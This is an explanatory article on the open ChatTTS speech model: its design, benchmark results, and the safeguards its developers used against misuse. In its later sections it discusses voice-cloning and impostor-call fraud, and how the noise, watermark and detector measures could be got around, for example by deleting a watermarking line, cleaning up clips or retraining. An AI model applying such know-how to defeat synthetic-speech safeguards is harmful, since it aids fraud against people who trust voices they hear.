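# ChatTTS: the open speech model whose public version was deliberately degraded to deter misuse

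## What is ChatTTS, and why did it spread so fast?

ChatTTS is a text-to-speech (TTS) model, software that turns written text into spoken audio. The developer group 2noise released it in late May 2024 on GitHub, the main site where programmers share code, and within days it topped the site's trending list. ChatTTS speaks Chinese and English, and 2noise designed it to give chatbots a voice for dialogue, with the laughs, pauses and filler words of ordinary talk. 2noise made the public version worse on purpose, adding noise and lowering the audio quality, hoping to make it less useful to criminals.

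A speech model like ChatTTS consists of weights, which are the numbers it learned in training, and the code that runs them. A company that sells speech through a website can keep the weights on its own computers and close a customer's account. 2noise instead published its weights on Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, so anyone who downloads them can run ChatTTS at home without going through 2noise. The group says on the project's front page, *ChatTTS*, that a 30-second clip requires 4 gigabytes of graphics memory, which an ordinary gaming computer has.

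Much of the worry about open speech models concerns voice cloning, the imitation of a particular person's voice. "Zero-shot" cloning needs only a short recording and no further training. The programmer Simon Willison recorded himself reading a page of his website, and Qwen3-TTS, an open model, then read new text in his voice. Another open model needs only five seconds of audio, according to The Decoder's *Resemble AI drops Chatterbox Turbo*. The obvious misuse is a phone call in the voice of a relative or an employer. The research lab Kyutai (2025), whose model works from a 10-second sample, withheld the cloning function "to prevent abuse" and offered a library of ready-made voices.

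All three of those models came out after ChatTTS, which at launch only generated voices at random. Users could save a voice they liked and reuse it, but 2noise provided no way to input a recording of someone until a later version.

### Who 2noise is

2noise, the group behind ChatTTS, has disclosed very little about itself. Its Hugging Face profile, under the name "2Noise", lists a website address, the handle "anyvoiceai" and a single model, but no people or parent organisation. For contact, it offers a general email address and chat groups on Discord and the Chinese app QQ. In an early version of the project's front page, preserved by the open-source index Ecosyste.ms, 2noise thanked "wlu-audio lab" for early algorithm experiments and linked to Westlake University in Hangzhou. That acknowledgement does not establish an affiliation, and it remains unknown who belongs to 2noise, who paid for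 the training and whether a company stands behind it. In the description that accompanies the model weights, 2noise asked the public for computing power and data to train larger models, which weakly suggests a small team rather than a well-funded laboratory.

On 2 June 2024, Alan_Swift (2024) claimed in *Show HN*, a post on the programmers' forum Hacker News, to have developed ChatTTS over nine months after a frustrating chatbot project. Nothing 2noise has published about itself supports this claim. The post's list of features matches the GitHub page almost word for word, but this doesn't show whether the claim is true, since anyone, including the real developer, could have copied the page. The most visible contributor in 2noise's *Releases*, the project's change notes, is the GitHub user fumiama, who made more than half of the listed changes in the two biggest updates. It is unclear whether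 fumiama belongs to the group or volunteers for it.

### Two models, two licences

The name ChatTTS covers two models, and only one of them is public. 2noise trained the main model on more than 100,000 hours of Chinese and English audio and did not release it. The public model was trained on 40,000 hours, "without SFT". SFT, or supervised fine-tuning, usually follows the long first round of training on bulk data. Developers show the model selected examples of the output they want, which makes its behaviour more dependable. People who downloaded ChatTTS therefore got something closer to an unfinished model, even apart from the added noise.

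In the first version of the front page, 2noise wrote that "our model" had more than 100,000 hours of training data and mentioned the downloadable 40,000-hour version only in the next sentence. A hurried reader would have assumed the download was trained on the larger amount. It is hard to judge from outside how much better the main model sounds, because 2noise doesn't compare the two on the project page.

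2noise says only that the recordings came from "publicly available sources" and that it claims no ownership or copyright over them. It does not say whose voices they contain or whether those people agreed. One early user asked on the project's public issue tracker whether 2noise would open the dataset, or how it had obtained so much audio. Ecosyste.ms' *2noise/ChatTTS issues and pull requests* records no reply.

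The code and the weights carry separate licences:

| | Licence | What others may do |
|---|---|---|
| Code | AGPLv3+ (GNU Affero General Public License, version 3 or later) | Run, change and share it, even for money, if they pass on the source code of their version under the same terms. This also applies when people only use a changed version over a network. |
| Weights | CC BY-NC 4.0 (Creative Commons Attribution-NonCommercial) | Copy, share and adapt them with credit to 2noise, but not for commercial purposes. |

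A business could lawfully build a product on ChatTTS's code but not on the weights 2noise published, and the code can't produce speech without weights. 2noise also describes the released model as "for academic purposes only".

2noise originally released the code under different terms and switched it to the AGPL with version 0.2.0. The Ecosyste.ms index lists the licence of a copy of the repository from 29 May 2024 as "other". The first terms look hastily written, because they ruled out use for "any commercial or legal purposes", presumably a slip for "illegal", the word 2noise later used on the GitHub page.

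### From launch to 40,000 stars

The best date for the launch is 27 May 2024, when the project appeared on GitHub according to a Chinese developer's installation guide, *如何在本地部署ChatTTS?* ("How do you deploy ChatTTS locally?"; Laziko, 2024). It was certainly up by 29 May, when the copy was made.

Interest in ChatTTS rose sharply but briefly. According to Star History's *2noise/ChatTTS*, a record of GitHub rankings, the project ranked first on the trending list from 31 May to 2 June, fourth on 3 June and twenty-third on 4 June, then dropped off the list. GitHub users give stars to projects they like, and Laziko counted about 18,300 for ChatTTS by 4 June. *How the Homegrown Open‑Source ChatTTS Model Scored 20K Stars in One Week*, by the technology blogger ShiZhen AI, reported 20,000 within a week of release. The total was about 40,000 on 28 October 2026, so nearly half of the project's stars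 arrived in its first nine days. By that autumn, it was gaining 54 a week, according to Star History.

GitHub users had copied the ChatTTS repository about 4,200 times by October 2026, which suggests that a good number wanted to do more than bookmark it. Stars are weaker evidence of use, because many people who star a repository never install the software.

Development has nearly stopped since. DEV.co's *ChatTTS*, a software agency's catalogue entry, dates the latest version, 0.2.5, to 10 April 2026. Star History recorded no new code in the week before 28 October. Most of the changes 2noise lists after version 0.2.0 are maintenance, such as support for a newer edition of a mathematics library. In version 0.2.5, 2noise still described the public weights as the 40,000-hour model, so the burst of interest never led to a release of the larger one.

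Nobody surveyed the people who starred ChatTTS, so the reasons it spread have to come from what they wrote at the time. Naturalness comes up first. Laziko found the speech in the official demonstration video very close to a real person's, and the title of an early Hugging Face thread translates roughly as "this is really amazing, the voice is very natural". ShiZhen AI ranked ChatTTS above most open speech models for rhythm and intonation, but its wording was so close to 2noise's own that it hardly counts as a separate opinion. It must also have helped that the model was free and ran on a home computer. ChatTTS was also on the trending list for three days running, where every programmer who looked at the list could see it.

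The audience seems to have been largely Chinese. Most titles in the issue tracker are in Chinese, and 2noise opened a second QQ group early on because the first was full. Little press coverage from the time survives in any language, and most of it is by Chinese bloggers who mixed praise with installation steps. One post on the aggregator 53AI called ChatTTS the hottest open-source project of recent days. On Hacker News, Alan_Swift's post about what was then the top project on GitHub had two points and no comments when a blog copied it, but that may have been only minutes after it appeared, too soon to gauge interest.

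### What the first users built and asked for

At launch, ChatTTS was a tool for programmers. Users had to install a list of components and write a few lines of Python, and the installation often failed. Other people began making it easier to use almost immediately. An unofficial package was circulating by 31 May, and the blog post *ChatTTS的Python体验方法* (2024) ("How to try ChatTTS in Python") recommended it. The first hundred entries in the issue tracker include several home-made web pages where users can type text and hear the result, a guide to setting up the program on Windows, and a packaged version that runs without setup. The project's maintainers labelled many of these offers "ad".

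Some grew into projects of their own. ChatTTS-Forge, a web interface that Ecosyste.ms dates to 1 June, had 511 stars by the end of July. Its developer's change log, lenML's *Changelog* (2024), lists a tool for cleaning up the audio as early as 8 June. Another project offered one-click installation and a package for Windows computers with no internet connection. A directory of such work existed by 5 June, and Ecosyste.ms' *Awesome-ChatTTS* preserves its contents, which include enhanced versions, voice collections and video tutorials in Chinese and English. 2noise, which had itself released little more than an engine, endorsed the directory and still sends visitors there if they want a finished product.

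Because the voices were random, users began searching for ones they liked. Two early users asked how to get a woman's voice. Laziko published a script that generates the same sentence with 999 different random starting numbers, so that a listener could pick a favourite. The one-click installer's description, reproduced in Ecosyste.ms' *ChatTTS_colab*, calls this "音色抽卡" (drawing voices like cards), a phrase from games in which players try their luck for a rare character.

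Within days of the launch, other users were asking for a particular voice, usually their own. "Any plan to release fine tuning with your own voice?" is among the earliest requests in the tracker. A question about how to train one's own voice model received twelve comments, and a third user asked 2noise to include a training script. Here too, people outside 2noise offered ways to do it. A user on Hugging Face advertised a website for cloning one's own voice with ChatTTS, the directory listed a project that combined ChatTTS with the separate cloning tool OpenVoice, and lenML added a way to fine-tune voices on 18 June. None of this suggests crime, since people want their own voice for videos, audiobooks or out of curiosity, but a tool that accepts a recording of its user will generally accept a recording of somebody else.

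Users complained that ChatTTS mishandled anything other than plain words. Early reports in the part of the tracker that Ecosyste.ms covers describe misread numerals, letters and punctuation, and one user noticed that exclamation marks and minus signs came out as sounds. Laziko found that semicolons, question marks and ellipses did not work and that long texts had to be entered in pieces. About three months after launch, a Hugging Face user still reported that the model did not pronounce numbers. 2noise gradually worked around the problem, first by removing characters the model could not handle and later by adding a step for Chinese numbers to one of its example programs.

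Extra words were a worse fault for serious uses, because listeners cannot tell that they are not in the text. One user wrote that ChatTTS sometimes added a word or two, which ruled it out for formal news reading. ShiZhen AI also encountered garbled passages and found the conversion too slow for live conversation, a problem for a model meant for chatbots. A user in the tracker also complained about the speed, in a post titled, roughly, "the quality is good, but it's too slow to use".

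## How does ChatTTS produce conversational speech, and how good was it?

ChatTTS produces speech in four stages, and some of the early complaints about it, such as the extra words and the slow speed, follow from this design. It first rewrites the user's text, adding marks for pauses and laughter. An autoregressive model then turns the marked text into audio tokens, which are codes from a fixed set that each stand for a short slice of sound. The model produces its output one piece at a time, with each piece depending on those before it. A decoder converts this output into sound features, and a vocoder converts the features into a playable waveform.

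### Pauses, laughs and "um"

ChatTTS adds hesitations to the text because people rarely write them down. It does this in a step that 2noise calls "refine text", in which the same network that later generates the audio first rewrites the text. In an example from pyVideoTrans' *chattts faq*, a guide from the developer of a web interface for ChatTTS, the user's greeting began with "Hello there", a pause and "friends". ChatTTS turned this into `Hello there [uv_break] ah [uv_break] um [uv_break] friends` and put another "um" later in the sentence. The result sounds casual but includes words the user didn't type. The user who ruled ChatTTS out for news reading may have been hearing the effect of this step.

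Users can switch refinement off and place the marks by hand. 2noise demonstrates this with the sentence `What is [uv_break]your favorite english food?[laugh][lbreak]`. ChatTTS should pause after "What is", finish the question, laugh and pause again. Separate settings apply to a whole text:

| Mark or setting | Applies to | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| `[uv_break]` | One point in the text | A pause between words |
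| `[laugh]` | One point in the text | Laughter |
| `[lbreak]` | One point in the text | Presumably a longer pause, going by its name and its place at the end of the example; 2noise doesn't define it |
| `oral_0` to `oral_9` | The whole text | Apparently how informal the speech is, including how many filler words it has |
| `laugh_0` to `laugh_2` | The whole text | How much laughter refinement adds |
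| `break_0` to `break_7` | The whole text | How many pauses refinement adds |

The first three are the only word-level marks the public model supports, so a user can't mark a phrase as angry or sad.

The whole-text settings steer the refinement step. For example, a user writes `[oral_2][laugh_0][break_6]` to ask for a slightly informal rewrite with many pauses and no laughter. The settings have no effect when refinement is off. 2noise's food example turns refinement off but still includes them, so anyone who copied it and changed `break_6` to `break_0` would have heard no difference and might well have concluded that the controls were broken.

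ChatTTS's controls for pauses, laughter and speed may be weak. pyVideoTrans's developer, whose sample code leaves refinement on, heard no obvious difference between the lowest and highest settings for pauses or for laughter, and no significant difference from the speed setting. This is one person's listening test, but 2noise has published nothing to compare it with.

### From marked text to audio tokens

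A second of ChatTTS audio consists of 24,000 measurements, far too many for a model of this kind to predict one by one. The model instead predicts audio tokens, which a component called the DVAE converts to and from sound features. According to its settings file, 2Noise's *ChatTTS / config / dvae.yaml*, the DVAE splits the features of each slice of sound into two groups. It reduces each group to four numbers and rounds each number to one of five levels, which gives 5 × 5 × 5 × 5 = 625 possible codes. It then codes each group a second time to capture some of what the first rounding lost. Each slice therefore gets four codes, which together allow about 150 billion combinations, so a small set of codes can describe a great variety of sounds.

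The autoregressive model's settings, in *ChatTTS/config/gpt.yaml*, match this scheme. The model has 20 layers and produces four codes per step from a set of 626, the extra one presumably marking the end of speech. It can handle at most 4,096 steps in one go, which is probably one reason early users had to enter long texts in pieces.

At each step, the model assigns a probability to every possible code and picks one at random according to those probabilities. 2noise's example settings favour the most likely codes. They use a "temperature" of 0.3, which makes likely codes even more likely, and they exclude all codes outside the top 20 and then the less likely of those that remain. The choice is still partly random, so the same text in the same voice sounds a little different each time. A bad choice can also make the rest of the speech worse, because every later step builds on it. 2noise acknowledges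 that the model is unstable and advises users to generate several versions and pick a good one.

### From tokens to sound

The DVAE's own decoder can turn the tokens back into sound features, but by default ChatTTS uses a separate decoder built on the same design. Before choosing the four codes for the next slice of sound, the model computes 768 numbers that describe the slice in finer detail, and ChatTTS passes these numbers to the separate decoder. According to 2Noise's *ChatTTS / config / decoder.yaml*, this decoder has no rounding step, so it can use detail that the codes leave out. The tokens still shape the speech, since the model bases each new step on the codes it has already chosen.

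Both decoders produce a mel spectrogram, a chart of the sound's strength in each of 100 frequency bands, with about 94 values per band each second. Vocos, an existing vocoder that 2noise adopted, turns the chart into a waveform. *ChatTTS / config /vocos.yaml* sets the output at 24,000 samples per second, which can carry frequencies up to 12,000 hertz.

The DVAE also has an encoder, which turns recordings into tokens. ChatTTS doesn't need the encoder to generate speech, and 2noise left it out of the first release.

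### How a random voice becomes a permanent one

ChatTTS determines who seems to be speaking with a speaker embedding, a list of 768 numbers that accompanies the text into the audio-generating stage. To invent a voice, it draws 768 random values from a bell curve and rescales them:

*voice = average + spread × random draw*

Each position in the list has its own average and spread. 2noise supplied these in a small file with the weights, and presumably calculated them from the voices in the training data. The formula therefore produces a new point in the region where real voices lie. Numbers picked without these averages and spreads would probably produce a less human voice.

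By default, ChatTTS picks a new voice at random for every request. To keep a voice, a user saves the list of numbers that defines it or fixes the "seed", the starting number for the random choice. pyVideoTrans reported that seeds 2222, 6653 and 7869 gave male voices and 3333, 4099 and 5099 gave female ones. Users soon began sharing voices. The documentation for Xinference, a platform for running AI models, explains how to load voice 2155 from a list that a user had compiled and rated.

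A saved embedding fixes the general sound of a voice, but the rest of the process is random, so rhythm and delivery vary between clips, and sometimes the voice does too.

### Speed and memory

2noise lists a 4-gigabyte memory requirement and a real-time factor (computing time divided by audio length) of around 0.3 on an Nvidia RTX 4090, the top gaming card of the time. At that rate, a 30-second clip takes about 9 seconds to generate.

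This is fast for a voice-over but less impressive in conversation, because the launch version delivered a clip only when all of it was ready. A chatbot user would have waited three seconds for a ten-second answer on a 4090, and longer on the cheaper cards that meet the memory requirement. 2noise's roadmap included streaming, which plays the start of a clip while the computer generates the rest.

2noise also gives the speed as about seven "semantic tokens" per second. If these are audio tokens, that is hard to reconcile with a real-time factor of 0.3, because each token would have to cover almost half a second of speech. CosyVoice, a comparable model from the Chinese company Alibaba, uses 50 tokens per second of speech. 2noise may have been counting pieces of text.

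### How often listeners would hear the wrong word

Three groups of researchers tested the public ChatTTS in 2024 using the same basic method. The model reads a set of texts aloud, a speech recogniser transcribes the audio, and a program compares the transcript with the original text. The word error rate (WER) is the number of wrong, missing and added words divided by the number of words in the original. Chinese tests count characters instead, which gives the character error rate (CER). Because recognisers also make mistakes, the researchers ran recordings of human speech through them for comparison.

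The first of these tests appeared in July in *FunAudioLLM* (An, Chen and colleagues, 2024), and *CosyVoice 2* (Du, Wang and colleagues, 2024) followed in December. Both teams were at Alibaba and were presenting versions of CosyVoice, so they had an interest in ChatTTS doing worse. Shi, Shim and colleagues (2024) had less at stake in *VERSA*, where they ran ChatTTS as one of eleven speech models to demonstrate a toolkit for scoring audio. However, two of the other models came from ESPnet, a speech project that some of the team work on.

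All three took their English texts from "test-clean", a standard selection of audiobook readings, and used the speech recogniser Whisper. An and colleagues also tested Chinese, using texts from the Mandarin collection AISHELL-3 and a different recogniser.

| Test | ChatTTS | CosyVoice | Human recordings |
|---|---|---|---|
| An and colleagues, English WER | 8.32% | 2.89% | 2.66% |
| Du and colleagues, English WER | 6.84% | 2.89% | 2.66% |
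| Shi and colleagues, English WER | 7.09% | 4.95% | 2.59% |
| An and colleagues, Chinese CER | 3.87% | 3.82% | 2.52% |

In English, the recogniser got about one word in 12 to 15 wrong with ChatTTS, compared with one in 38 with human readers. That was poor even for an open model in 2024. Du and colleagues compared ChatTTS with their own new model and five other open projects, and it came last, behind GPT-SoVITS, with a word error rate of 5.13%, and EmotiVoice, with 3.14%. It placed eighth of eleven in a test by Shi and colleagues, in which two versions of the VALL-E design had word error rates above 25%.

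The exact figures are less reliable than the ranking. Both Alibaba papers give identical scores for human recordings and for CosyVoice, but their scores for ChatTTS differ by a point and a half, and neither paper explains why. An and colleagues averaged CosyVoice over five runs but give a single figure for ChatTTS, whose output also varies from run to run. They also reported that CosyVoice's error rate fell to 1.51% when they generated each clip five times and kept the most accurate. 2noise recommends roughly the same method to ChatTTS users, but An and colleagues didn't apply it to ChatTTS. CosyVoice also did noticeably worse when outsiders tested it, which reduced its lead over ChatTTS to about two points.

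The tests probably put ChatTTS at a slight disadvantage in other ways. They used audiobook prose, while ChatTTS was designed for dialogue. Shi and colleagues ran each developer's standard software without further tuning, which for ChatTTS would normally mean leaving refinement on, so every "um" it added could have counted as an error. Some models also struggled with the test's capitalised text. Shi and colleagues corrected the text for those models but did not say whether ChatTTS was among them.

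ChatTTS did much better in Chinese than in English. In Chinese, it practically tied with CosyVoice and scored 1.35 points below human recordings. 2noise labels English "still experimental" in its sample code, which is consistent with these results.

These scores are all from 2024, and open models have since done better. By December of that year, CosyVoice 2 had an English error rate of 2.47%, slightly lower than the rate for the human recordings.

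### The second voice

Despite its close result in Chinese, ChatTTS added or dropped characters unusually often. An and colleagues counted these errors separately and found 111 for ChatTTS, compared with 25 in the human recordings and about 24 for CosyVoice. In English, the count was 441 for ChatTTS and 92 for the human recordings.

An and colleagues blamed the Chinese errors on "speaker leaking", in which ChatTTS unexpectedly produces modal particles in another speaker's voice. Modal particles are short syllables such as *a* or *ne* that convey mood or attitude in Chinese, a little like "eh" or "right?" in English. 2noise lists "multi speakers" among the model's known faults, which seems to be the same problem.

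Neither group says where the second voice comes from. One plausible source is the training data, since listeners often murmur during a conversation, and a model trained on such recordings could learn to reproduce the murmurs. Refinement may also contribute by inserting fillers, but that wouldn't explain why they are in a different voice.

ChatTTS's autoregressive design makes this kind of instability more likely, but a better model could have avoided most of it. 2noise says the problem is typical of autoregressive models and "generally difficult to avoid". Shi and colleagues also concluded that such models are hard to make as stable as other designs unless someone filters out the bad clips. But CosyVoice is autoregressive too, and it added or dropped no more words than the human readers did.

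### Did ChatTTS have better prosody than its rivals?

2noise made its boldest claim about prosody (the rhythm, stress, pauses and intonation of speech), saying that ChatTTS "surpasses most of open-source TTS models". None of the three tests can settle whether this is true. A flat, robotic voice would get an excellent error rate if it pronounced every word clearly, and a lively one might score worse because it laughed and hesitated.

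Automatic quality scores don't help much either. They come from programs trained to predict how people would rate a clip, and they are affected by noise as well as delivery. The programs also give conflicting results. In the test by Shi and colleagues, one ranked ChatTTS ninth of eleven, and another scored it above the human recordings.

A proper test would have people listen to the same dialogue from several models and say which sounded most natural. 2noise published no such comparison and doesn't name the models it claims to beat. The best evidence for ChatTTS is praise from early users, but they had often heard only a demonstration video or a few clips they had picked themselves, which would show the model at its best.

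The controls for pauses and laughter were useful but not unique. An and colleagues compared seven open projects and credited Bark, OpenVoice and CosyVoice with fine-grained control as well. ChatTTS's pauses and laughs may still have been more convincing than those of most open models of mid-2024, particularly in Chinese, but nobody has measured this.

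## What did the developers do to deter misuse?

In a few lines of the disclaimer on the project's front page, 2noise said it wanted to limit the use of ChatTTS and stop "malicious actors" from using it for crime. It had added "a small amount of high-frequency noise" while training the 40,000-hour model and compressed the audio quality "as much as possible ...". It said it had also trained a detector to tell synthetic speech from real recordings, and planned to publish it. The wording has not changed since, and 2noise repeats it in the description of version 0.2.5.

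2noise also held back parts of the system and restricted use through its licence. Withholding one of those parts, the DVAE's encoder, probably did more to limit misuse at launch than the noise did, though the disclaimer doesn't describe the missing parts as safeguards.

### When the statement appeared

The statement was public by 5 June 2024, nine days after the launch. On that date, lenML's ChatTTS-Forge project saved a copy of 2noise's front page that included the statement's full text.

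It is less clear whether the statement was there from the start. Someone's copy of the model's Hugging Face description, labelled "0528", contains only one warning, 2noise's disclaimer that the material is for academic purposes. The label is probably a date, since 2noise edited the description on 28 May. 2noise may therefore have written the statement in the following week, but the GitHub front page is a separate document and could have carried it from the first day.

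2noise says it added the noise during training, so the noise must predate the weights people downloaded. Some early users may have heard it before an explanation was available.

### What the noise would sound like

Whatever noise 2noise added, ChatTTS can reproduce only the part below its limit of 12,000 hertz (vibrations per second). A recording needs at least two measurements for every vibration, roughly one for the upswing and one for the downswing:

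*highest frequency = measurements per second ÷ 2 = 24,000 ÷ 2 = 12,000 hertz*

With too few measurements, a high tone looks like a lower one. At 24,000 measurements per second, a 13,000-hertz tone gives the same numbers as an 11,000-hertz tone. Audio software therefore filters out everything above 12,000 hertz before converting a recording to this rate.

Most people can hear noise just below 12,000 hertz, although hearing at these frequencies declines with age. The noise is a thin, steady hiss, a little like an old cassette. Speech has little energy in this range. Vowels lie mostly below 4,000 hertz, though sharp consonants such as "s" reach much higher. A listener would still understand every word but might notice the hiss in the pauses and assume the recording was poor quality.

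2noise never specified the noise's frequency or level, so readers can't tell from its statement how much the noise should bother a listener. Noise around 5,000 hertz would overlap with the consonants, and removing it would dull the voice, while noise around 11,000 hertz would be much easier to filter out. Hiss with a tenth of the amplitude of the speech would be obvious, but many listeners would miss it at a hundredth. "A small amount" suggests a level nearer the fainter end.

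### What MP3 discards

MP3 makes audio files smaller by leaving out detail that listeners are unlikely to notice. The encoder cuts the sound into short overlapping stretches and splits each one by frequency. It then estimates what listeners would not hear, mainly quiet sounds close in frequency to louder ones. It stores the audible parts fairly precisely and the rest crudely or not at all. Converting the file to another format later does not restore the lost detail.

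The damage depends on the bitrate, the amount of data the encoder may use per second. At ChatTTS's sampling rate, uncompressed audio takes 384 kilobits per second if each measurement has the usual 16 bits, while the MP3 standard allows between 8 and 160. A single voice sounds almost the same as the original at 160 kilobits per second, but dull and watery, with smeared consonants, at 8.

2noise did not give the bitrate either. "As much as possible" probably meant as much as 2noise could without ruining the model. Taken literally, it would mean the lowest setting, which is hard to reconcile with early users' praise for how natural the speech sounded.

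The MP3 compression may have removed some of the high-frequency noise before the model could learn it, because MP3 encoders usually discard the highest frequencies first at low bitrates. That could only have happened if 2noise added the noise before compressing the recordings, and the statement doesn't give the order. If 2noise compressed them first, both flaws would have survived.

### Did 2noise compress the training audio or the output?

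It is also unclear from the statement whether 2noise compressed the recordings it trained ChatTTS on or the clips ChatTTS produces. The early example code doesn't support the second reading, because it saved the speech as WAV files, which normally keep every measurement of the sound.

At first, some users were unsure how to save the audio. One asked "How to save output to a wav or mp3?", according to Ecosyste.ms' *GitHub / 2noise/ChatTTS issues and pull requests*, and another contributor twice proposed adding code that saves WAV files. ChatTTS returned raw audio samples, which these users could store in any format.

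2noise made MP3 the default output only in version 0.1.1. Its change notes list this under "Optimized", along with better sound on Apple computers and clearer function names, and don't mention misuse. After the change, 2noise's command-line program saved MP3s, but its Python examples still saved WAV files, so the output format was never a barrier.

If MP3 compression did degrade the public model, it most likely did so through the training audio. ChatTTS would have learned from recordings that had already lost fine detail, so its speech would lack that detail even when saved as a WAV file. A listener can't tell deliberate damage from ordinary flaws in the data, because 2noise took its recordings from public sources and a lot of online audio is already compressed.

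### Why 2noise put the flaw in the weights

A speech model learns to imitate its training recordings, including their faults. If there is hiss behind every voice, the upper bands of the sound features are always a little too strong, even when the speaker pauses. The model learns to produce features with the same excess, and the vocoder turns it into audible hiss. No single setting can switch the noise off, because the flaw is spread across a huge number of weights, along with everything else the model has learned about speech.

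2noise could instead have trained a clean model and added the noise to each finished clip. A watermark, a hidden signal that lets software identify generated audio later, can be added the same way. This method is simpler and gives the developer exact control over the signal, but anyone who runs ChatTTS at home has the code and can delete the line or two that adds it. The AGPL licence allows them to make that change. The method suits a company that generates speech on its own computers, because customers receive only the marked clip.

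Training the flaw into the model therefore made sense for a public release, but it had drawbacks. Honest users got the same hiss as criminals, and 2noise could not turn it off for a researcher it trusted or adjust it in copies people had already downloaded. Users can also try to get around the flaw by cleaning up the finished clip or retraining part of the model on better recordings.

A watermark needs a pattern that software can recognise reliably and that ordinary recordings don't contain. Many real recordings have hiss, so noise of this kind isn't automatically a watermark. 2noise never said that its noise had such a pattern or that its detector checked for it.

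### The parts 2noise held back

The public version couldn't clone voices at launch, mainly because it lacked the DVAE's encoder. Cloning in a model like ChatTTS usually starts with the encoder, which turns a short recording of the person into audio tokens. The autoregressive model receives these tokens, a transcript of the recording and the new text, and continues in the same voice. Without the encoder, users had no ready way to give the model a sample of a particular person's voice.

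The missing encoder also made it harder to fine-tune the model on someone's voice, which normally involves converting many recordings of that person into tokens and training the model to predict them. Without the encoder, users were left to try random voices until one resembled the target. That might produce a voice of the right sex and approximate age, but closely matching a particular person would take a lot of luck.

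2noise doesn't seem to have intended to withhold the encoder permanently. Its first roadmap listed the release of the "VQ encoder", its early name for the same component, together with code for LoRA, a fine-tuning method that takes relatively little compute. In early June, betterme (2024), in *可以克隆吗* ("Can it clone?"), asked the owner of an online ChatTTS demo about cloning, and the owner replied that later versions would support it. It is unclear whether the owner had any connection to 2noise. The group may have held the encoder back for safety, because it wasn't ready, or to keep an advantage over competitors.

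The larger model, by contrast, never appeared on the roadmap, so 2noise apparently had no plan to publish it. Safety could be one reason, but a developer hoping to sell speech technology would also keep its best model private, and 2noise invites "formal inquiries" about the model by email.

2noise also did not release a version with emotion control at launch, but its roadmap listed one as a future release of the 40,000-hour model.

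### The promised detector

The detector was the only safeguard in the statement that was meant for people other than ChatTTS users. A video site could run it on uploads, and a journalist could run it on a suspicious recording. 2noise was well placed to build one because it could generate as much ChatTTS speech as it wanted and train the detector to distinguish that speech from real recordings.

2noise did not say how accurate the detector was, how often it flagged real speech as synthetic, or whether it worked on speech from other models or on clips that had been filtered or sent through a phone line. The group planned to release the detector but gave no date. Its roadmap omitted the detector but listed the encoder, which would make cloning possible.

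There is a reasonable case for keeping a detector private, since a forger who has a copy can alter a clip until it passes. But a detector that only 2noise can run helps a bank or a newsroom only if 2noise checks clips for them, which it never offered to do. Nor did it propose the compromise of giving the detector to selected organisations.

### Which kinds of misuse each restraint could affect

The restraints apply to different kinds of misuse:

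| Restraint | Did 2noise present it as a safeguard? | Misuse it could plausibly affect |
|---|---|---|
| High-frequency noise | Yes | Fake recordings that people hear on good speakers or headphones, such as a false witness statement in a video |
| MP3 compression | Yes | Passing off generated speech as a professional recording, such as a fake advertisement or news bulletin |
| Detector, once published | Yes | Spreading fake recordings through sites or newsrooms that check audio |
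| No encoder | No | Impersonating a particular person, such as a relative, an employer or a politician |
| No larger model | No | Long automated scam calls, in which a stray word or a change of voice could give the machine away |
| No control over emotions | No | Calls that depend on panic, such as a plea from a supposed kidnap victim |
| Licence | Partly; it bars illegal as well as commercial use | Abuse by a company with a name and address, such as a business that sells fake customer testimonials |

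Withholding the encoder addressed voice cloning, the misuse people fear most from speech models, but many frauds don't require a familiar voice. A caller pretending to be from a bank only needs to sound like a plausible employee, because the victim has never heard the real one. One of ChatTTS's random voices would have been enough for this from the first day. 2noise's only safeguards against this kind of fraud were the lower audio quality, the weaker model and the licence.

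The licence would do little to deter a fraudster who is already breaking the law. It could deter a legitimate company, which has a reputation to protect and could face a lawsuit from 2noise. But 2noise would first have to show that the company's audio came from ChatTTS, which could be difficult without a reliable watermark or detector.

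## How far could these safeguards hinder misuse?

2noise's safeguards probably did little to hinder a determined fraudster. In automatic tests, the degraded model sounded about as clean as its rivals, and an ordinary phone line would have filtered out most or all of the noise. Withholding the encoder was a bigger obstacle to voice cloning, but 2noise published the encoder about seven weeks after the launch.

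### Did the public model sound noticeably worse?

In 2024, Du and colleagues compared ChatTTS with its rivals on word errors and audio quality. They measured audio quality with NMOS, a program's prediction of how people would rate a clip on a scale from 1 to 5.

| Speech | NMOS |
|---|---|
| CosyVoice 2 | 3.96 |
| CosyVoice | 3.93 |
| GPT-SoVITS | 3.93 |
| EmotiVoice | 3.93 |
| ChatTTS | 3.89 |
| OpenVoice | 3.87 |
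| Parler-TTS | 3.86 |
| Human recordings | 3.84 |

ChatTTS's NMOS score was only 0.04 points below CosyVoice's and 0.05 above that of the human recordings, which came last. If NMOS measured everything listeners hear, the deliberate flaws would hardly matter.

The human recordings' low score is a reason for doubt. They are LibriVox audiobooks, which volunteers read at home and the site publishes as MP3 files. The recordings have room noise and compression of their own, which may be why ChatTTS scored higher.

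The noise may also not have affected NMOS at all. Du and colleagues took the score from DNSMOS P.835, a program for judging how well software suppresses background noise. It should be good at detecting hiss, but it works on audio with 16,000 measurements per second, which can't contain anything above 8,000 hertz. ChatTTS can produce sound up to 12,000 hertz. If 2noise put the noise above 8,000 hertz, it could not have changed the score.

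A second program, NISQA, designed for audio with a wider range of frequencies, gave ChatTTS a somewhat worse result. *AUDETER* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025), a large collection of synthetic speech for testing detectors, reports NISQA scores for its clips. ChatTTS scored between 4.26 and 4.47, depending on the texts, and CosyVoice between 4.75 and 4.82. A high-frequency flaw could produce such a gap, but so could many other things. Bark and F5-TTS, which have no known deliberate noise, scored lower than ChatTTS. NISQA also gave one OpenVoice voice slightly more than 5, which is supposed to be the maximum score.

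Neither program can replace listeners. *Beyond the Benchmark* (Baroudi, Labrak and colleagues, 2026) tested newer speech models with eighteen automatic measures and a listening test, and the measures ranked the models differently from the listeners. For ChatTTS, the useful experiment would be to play people the same sentences from the public model and from an otherwise identical one trained on clean audio. Only 2noise is well placed to do this, and it has published no such comparison.

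### What users made of the noise

Early users praised ChatTTS for sounding natural even though they were hearing the degraded version, which suggests that many of them either didn't notice the noise or didn't mind it. *SpeechFake* (Huang, Gu and colleagues, 2025), another collection of synthetic speech, provides similar weak evidence. Human reviewers checked about 1% of the clips from each speech generator and threw out any with "excessive noise" or obvious distortion, and ChatTTS stayed in the collection.

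Some users complained about noise, though not necessarily the noise 2noise had added. In July 2024, huai-ying (2024) reported a problem in ChatTTS-Forge, the unofficial web interface, in *流式输出声音有杂音* ("There is noise in the streamed audio"). The interface's maintainer labelled the noise a bug and replied that 2noise was already investigating. 2noise later listed a fix for intermittent glitches in streamed audio, probably the same fault.

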